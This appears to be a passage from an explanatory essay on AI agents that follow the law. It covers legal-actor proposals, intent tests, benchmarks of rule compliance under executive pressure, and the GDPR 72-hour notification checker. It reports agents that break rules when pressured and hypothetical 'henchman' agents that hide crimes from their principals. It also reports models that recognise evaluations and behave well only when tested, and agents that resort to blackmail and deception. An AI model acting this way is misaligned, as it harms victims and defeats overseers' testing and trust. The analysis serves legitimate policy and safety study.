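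The Alcaraz taxi, the care robot's rules and the data-transfer verifier have been tried in simulations, worked examples and constructed cases, but none of the studies reports results from a system in regular use. Trading firms run filters and monitors on live orders every day, so these have a much longer record, including failures such as Knight Capital's. Testing whether normative agents do better would mean running one on real roads alongside a conventional planner with an external filter, and having lawyers judge both sets of traces without knowing which system produced them.

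## AI agents that read the law themselves

Alcaraz's taxi and the care robot can follow only norms that somebody has encoded for them. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read a statute in ordinary language. Companies now build agents on such models to browse the web, write software and deal with other people on a user's behalf. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law should place duties directly on these agents and require designs that rigorously satisfy those duties.

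O'Keefe and colleagues argue that because people use computers to commit fraud, extortion and many other offences, an agent that works at a computer as well as a human expert could commit them too. Making the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) liable gives the principal a reason to prevent this, but liability is sometimes a weak safeguard, especially in government, where immunities protect officials and the state. Earlier scholars, including Leenes and Lucivero, expected that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think that language models have removed this obstacle.

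The evidence available to O'Keefe and colleagues in early 2025 was mixed. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied a given rule to the facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled what a rule said only 59.2% of the time. An agent should therefore look up the statute instead of relying on memory. O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on how quickly models are improving, and expect agents to consult human lawyers in hard cases.

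### Loyal agents that break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. A henchman may still obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. Like Holmes's bad man, it obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it, but it avoids them for its principal's sake rather than its own.

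An AI henchman would suit a criminal better than a human accomplice in some ways. It would not testify in exchange for a shorter sentence, its memory might be erasable, and it could hide its offences even from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Some demand might also come from ordinary customers who don't mind an agent breaking the law in small ways for them. Without legal intervention, developers would have a commercial reason to meet this demand.

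The law already limits the loyalty of human agents. An employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction and remains personally liable after obeying one. Companies, which are also artificial actors, face similar limits. In the United States, courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors who deliberately cause a company to break the law breach their duty to it. O'Keefe and colleagues want the loyalty of AI agents to be limited in the same way.

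The most detailed example concerns a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor, the pharmacist withholds the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. A federal statute, section 1983, lets him sue the warden. The state will probably pay the damages, even though its immunity prevents him from suing it directly.

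Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note. The prisoner suffers the same injury but has nobody to sue. Section 1983 applies only to a "person", so the prisoner cannot sue the agent. The pharmacist was deceived, and the state is still immune and has no damages to pay on anyone's behalf.

A legislature could close this gap by making the state pay for harm its software causes. That would compensate the prisoner but not save his sight, and it would not replace the official who refuses an illegal order. A soldier ordered to kill the president's political rival has a legal duty to disobey and also fears prison, which an agent does not. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore suggest that Congress should fund government agents only if they follow the law, which the government would have to prove through a specified evaluation before deploying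 them. They take no firm position on private users, because the police and civil courts can probably handle much of the enforcement there.

### Duties without rights

American law currently imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan concede that telling an AI to follow the law today is like telling a cow or a rock to follow it, since no law applies to any of them. They propose a new category, the "legal actor". An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has any rights.

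An agent that can read a law and adjust its behaviour could have duties without rights. Small children are already in nearly the opposite position, with many rights and few duties, because they cannot yet reason about what others are owed. The historical precedent for duties without rights is ugly, since slave codes imposed duties on people and gave them no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this precedent for completeness and reject it as a model. They also acknowledge that once agents matter economically, there may be strong pressure to give them rights.

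The vehicle, trading and drone laws described earlier place duties only on people and organisations. This proposal would also place duties on the agent itself, while its developer and principal would have a separate duty to ensure that it complies. That separate duty answers critics who fear that companies will blame their products. O'Keefe and colleagues compare an agent to a knife that could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade. Requiring the knife to do so would be reasonable and would not make the stabber any less guilty.

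Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that some legal systems already have something close to a legal actor. Spain recognises "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and the community of owners in a block of flats. These entities have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets and can be sued in their own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. Under this model, a regulator would authorise an AI agent before its release and review it again after major retraining, and the courts would take damages from money set aside for the purpose.

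The investment fund analogy shows where the money to compensate victims could come from, but it is less helpful on how to make agents obey the law. A fund's decisions are made by its managers, who can read the rules and lose their licence. Keeping an agent's assets separate could also leave victims worse off. If an agent's fund holds €1 million and the agent causes €5 million of damage, victims might be unable to recover the other €4 million from the developer, who could then be better off than under ordinary liability. This risk comes from the fund model, not from O'Keefe and colleagues, who do not propose to change the existing liability rules.

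### What an agent knows and intends

Many offences require a particular state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires at least some awareness that a statement is false, so a seller who repeats a false statement in good faith has not committed it. Critics object that software has no intentions, and that treating it as if it did is anthropomorphism.

O’Keefe and colleagues reply that many philosophers understand intention mainly as a plan, or a disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it. Software could have this without having feelings. They add that the law can be pragmatic about the question, as it is when it attributes intent to companies. They describe several methods that courts could use, alone or together:

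- Treat information as known if somebody entered it into the system for the task, and treat the principal's instructions as evidence of intent.
- Read the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before acting.
- Use interpretability research, which tries to relate the calculations inside a model to concepts that people understand.
- Replace the mental element with an objective test, such as whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

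Suppose an agent advertises a used car as having done 60,000 km when it has done 160,000. The methods can give different answers depending on how the mistake happened.

| What happened | Information entered counts as known | Written reasoning | Reasonable person with the same information and abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gave the agent the false figure and nothing else | did not know | no sign of knowledge | no breach |
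| The true figure was on page 212 of a file that the agent received | knew | no sign of knowledge | probably a breach, since the agent can read the whole file |
| The agent wrote that the true figure would lower the price | knew | knew | breach |

The second row is difficult because a human seller could plausibly have missed page 212, but that excuse is weaker for software that processes the whole file in seconds. The written reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because researchers have found that such text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. A lack of incriminating reasoning therefore proves little, although its presence is good evidence of knowledge.

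A simpler option for designers is to build an agent that never makes false statements when trying to obtain someone's property. It would then comply with the law against deceptive selling whatever its mental states, if it has any. But such an agent might refuse to repeat anything the owner said without independent proof, and so be of little use for selling cars. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of method to further research.

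### Disputed, unjust and conflicting laws

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, rather than obey every law perfectly. They are also open to letting an agent take some legal risk. Most lawyers would accept a 5% chance that a contract clause is invalid, but none would accept the same chance that an act is murder. Risk here means the chance that a fair court, knowing all the facts, would find a breach. If it meant the chance of getting caught, an agent could make an unlawful plan acceptable by hiding the evidence.

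Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, have raised the more basic objection that legality is a poor proxy for what people want. Legislators wrote today's laws for today's technology, and badly drafted laws can stay in force for decades because nobody enforces them. If an agent already understood and shared human preferences, legal constraints could only make its choices worse.

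The objection is sound for such an agent, but nobody knows how to build one. Most alignment work aims only to make an agent do what its principal intends. A principal can intend a crime, so something else has to limit the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to ethical values chosen by a developer, because a democratic legislature has more legitimacy than a company's staff. Laws are also written down, with established procedures for interpreting and changing them.

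Hernandez Delgado doubts that aligning agents with the law avoids the difficulties of aligning them with values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may replace a forbidden action with the closest one the wording allows. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers used to avoid the report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986. Before then, an agent would have refused to split deposits only if it understood the purpose of the reporting rule and cared about it. Hernandez Delgado argues that following the spirit of the law "collapses back into value alignment". That seems too strong, because judges routinely interpret statutes by their purpose, and the text, precedents and legislative history narrow the question considerably. But an agent still cannot avoid judgement by sticking to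 the law.

Laws can also reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes even requires immoral acts, so a developer may want to add ethical limits. Their argument from legitimacy applies to democracies. If a dictator writes the laws, an agent that refuses only unlawful orders would obey most of the dictator's orders.

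Conflicts between different countries' laws are a more common problem. Suppose an American court orders a company to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and EU data protection law forbids the transfer. An agent managing the company's records breaks EU law by sending the emails and risks contempt of court by withholding them. The defeasible rules described earlier resolve conflicts by priority, but no authority above both legal systems has ranked their laws. The sensible course is to stop and ask a lawyer, who might negotiate a narrower order. An agent could do that for a request with a two-week deadline, but not for thousands of small decisions a day.

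### Refusing an unlawful order

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, disagree with O'Keefe and colleagues about who should make the final decision. They regard even autonomous machines as tools that extend a person's will. In their view, a machine should be able to refuse a command that breaks a norm, and should explain which norm and why the norm exists. But a person who understands that the command breaks the norm and assumes liability for the breach should be able to require the machine to obey.

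They limit this power according to the reason for the refusal. A user may override a refusal that rests on law, ethics or the user's own safety. Nobody can override a refusal that protects people nearby, because those people have not agreed to the risk. Damage to the machine and loss of efficiency justify an override only in an emergency.

In one of their examples, a passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because she needs to get to hospital. The taxi refuses, and she forces it to turn. A law-following agent might make the turn without an override, since many legal systems excuse a minor breach that is necessary to prevent serious harm. It would have to recognise that defence and treat the passenger's claim as true. In another example, the passenger only wants to save time and points out that the street is empty and has no cameras. The taxi refuses again. Under the general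 rule, a passenger who accepted liability could overrule it, but the kind of agent O'Keefe and colleagues propose would keep refusing if traffic law were among the laws it had to follow.

The override works badly when the person who accepts liability won't face consequences for the breach, such as a president who is immune from prosecution or a fraudster the police will never find. Slavkovik and colleagues also describe an assistant that refuses on ethical grounds to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or bank details. Users may override ethical refusals, so a criminal could insist on sending the emails by accepting liability he doesn't expect to face, unless the victims' losses count as harm to people nearby.

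But if nobody can overrule an agent, its mistakes about the law go uncorrected. The single-agent verifier for Japanese data transfers rejected most of the clearly lawful uses, and a company that could not correct the verifier would have had to stop using it. Germany's rules for driverless vehicles are a workable compromise because they let the technical supervisor, but not a passenger, approve an otherwise unlawful manoeuvre.

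### Compliance under pressure

A benchmark in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language-model agents often stop complying with rules when someone senior urgently wants a result. The researchers used a language model to extract 847 rules from sources such as EU and Chinese data protection law, the EU's AI Act and technical security standards. Other models turned the rules into 4,128 scenarios with simulated databases, files and servers. For example, a group of agents might have to produce a salary report while messages that appear to come from the chief executive demand it before a deadline. An auditing program then checks the log of everything the agents did.

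The table shows results for five of the twelve models when the agents faced both authority and urgency.

| Model | Tasks completed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini-3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude-3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |

The agents were able to comply. Without pressure, GPT-5's compliance rate was 99.1%, and an appeal to authority alone reduced it to 40.2%. Compliance also depended on how the agents were organised. With GPT-4o, a hierarchy of agents that divided up the work had a compliance rate of 38.5%, while a single agent that wrote down its reasoning between actions reached 72.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent in the hierarchy attends to its own part of the task and none keeps track of the whole policy. The single agent completed 88.5% of its tasks, compared with 96.8% for the hierarchy.

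The compliance rate is an average share of rules kept, weighted by seriousness, so 35.2% does not mean that about a third of the runs were lawful. Zhao and colleagues also multiply the compliance rate by the completion rate to get a combined score, which can mislead. Suppose agent A completes one task while breaking every rule and fails another while keeping every rule. Agent B completes one task lawfully and fails another while breaking every rule. Both score 50% for compliance, 50% for completion and 25% combined, but only B completed a task lawfully. A regulator would need to know how many tasks an agent completed without a breach.

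Some of the recorded breaches would probably not be illegal, either. A chief executive can often waive a voluntary security standard (a "power" in Hohfeld's terms) but not data protection law (a "disability"), and the rules include both kinds. An agent that obeyed her when she waived a voluntary standard may have acted correctly. Zhao and colleagues do not report that lawyers checked the extracted rules, and newer models have since replaced those they tested.

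### Agents that behave well when tested

Hernandez Delgado's main technical criticism is that an agent may only appear to follow the law, which she calls "performative compliance". She cites research from 2024 in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to pass. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, agents resorted to blackmail and deception without being told to, sometimes despite an explicit prohibition. She argues that the danger of performative compliance undermines any scheme that relies on certification before release.

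By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30,000 test tasks without a breach to show that an agent breaks the law less than once in 10,000 tasks. If the agent recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 10% provide any evidence, so the evaluator needs about 300,000. No number of tests is enough if the agent recognises them all, and in practice the evaluator does not know what percentage it recognises.

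O'Keefe and colleagues accept that present training methods cannot guarantee lawful agents. Hernandez Delgado objects that they give no technical reason to think law is easier to instil than any other value. She recommends a benchmark that checks whether agents behave differently when tested, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and monitoring after release with the power to restrict what the agent can do. Monitoring is probably the most dependable of the three because it does not require the agent's good faith.

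### Reading compared with encoding

An agent that retrieves and consults a statute before acting fits the definition of a normative agent, because it represents the norm explicitly, in words. Reading the law and encoding it have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Reading the law | Encoding the law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any law the agent can find, including vague terms | Only the norms that somebody has written in formal terms |
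| Consistency | The answer may change with the wording, the pressure or the model version | The same recorded facts always give the same answer, even a wrong one |
| Auditability | The agent gives reasons in prose, which may not be its real reasons | A lawyer can inspect each rule and follow it to the conclusion |
| Updating | The agent can use an amended text as soon as it retrieves it | Somebody has to rewrite the rule and test it again |

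The best argument for having agents read the law themselves is that they can cover more of it than hand-formalised rules do. Researchers took years to formalise a few dozen traffic rules, and an office agent might need employment, tax, privacy and consumer law in a single afternoon. An agent that reads the law can also give an opinion on how to apply open-textured terms such as "reasonable", though its opinion has no special authority.

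An agent that reads the law does not always keep up with changes automatically. When Japan renumbered its rule on the purposes of data use, such an agent needed no new code, but most of what its model had learned in training probably still referred to the old number. If the agent had relied on memory, it would have fluently cited the wrong provision.

The two methods also fail differently. An encoded rule with a wrong threshold makes the same error in every case the threshold affects, so a reviewer who finds one error can trace the rest. If an agent misreads 1% of 10,000 files, it makes 100 errors in no obvious pattern, and a reviewer who checks 100 files at random has a 37% chance of missing them all.

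### A model that interprets and a program that checks

An agent can combine the two methods by using a language model to interpret the vague parts of a law and a formal checker to test the parts that can be stated precisely. For example, Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The formal checker can easily test whether 72 hours have passed, but the language model would have to judge the risk.

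Suppose that an agent handles security incidents for a company:

1. A language model reads the article and the incident report. It records when the company became aware of the breach, and whether a risk to people is likely, unlikely or uncertain, with its reasons and the passages it relied on.
2. The system treats "uncertain" as "likely", so doubt leads to a notification, and a lawyer reviews every "unlikely".
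3. A checking program tests the log against a formula, with time in hours.
4. If the deadline is near and the log contains no notification, the program alerts a person.

The formula in the third step is

G (becomesAware ∧ ¬riskUnlikely ⇒ F[0,72] notify)

or, in words: whenever the company becomes aware of a breach and a risk is not unlikely, it notifies the authority at some point in the next 72 hours.

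The checker helps in large part because pressure doesn't affect its result. A message from the chief executive might persuade an agent to postpone the notification, but it wouldn't change the output of a program that compares two times. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has a similar structure. A model extracts the rules and, in one version, fixed checks on the log determine whether the agents followed them.

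The checker is only as reliable as the facts it receives. An agent can avoid a notification by describing the risk as unlikely, because the formula will then report no breach. The model doing the task should therefore not also do the interpreting, and the model that interprets should not see messages that argue for a particular answer. Two copies of the same model might still make the same mistake, so the lawyer's review remains necessary.

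The formula also omits the part of the duty that forbids undue delay. A company passes the check if it notifies the authority after 71 hours, even if it could have done so in two and has arguably delayed unduly. A second, shorter limit would catch many such cases, but someone would have to choose that limit.

Even the start of the 72-hour period depends on an unsettled legal question. Suppose the agent detects the breach in a server log at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and no employee sees its report until 9 a.m. on Monday. If the agent's detection counts as the company's awareness, 55 of the 72 hours have already passed. If awareness requires a human being, the company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday. The agent can calculate either deadline, but a court or regulator has to decide which one applies.
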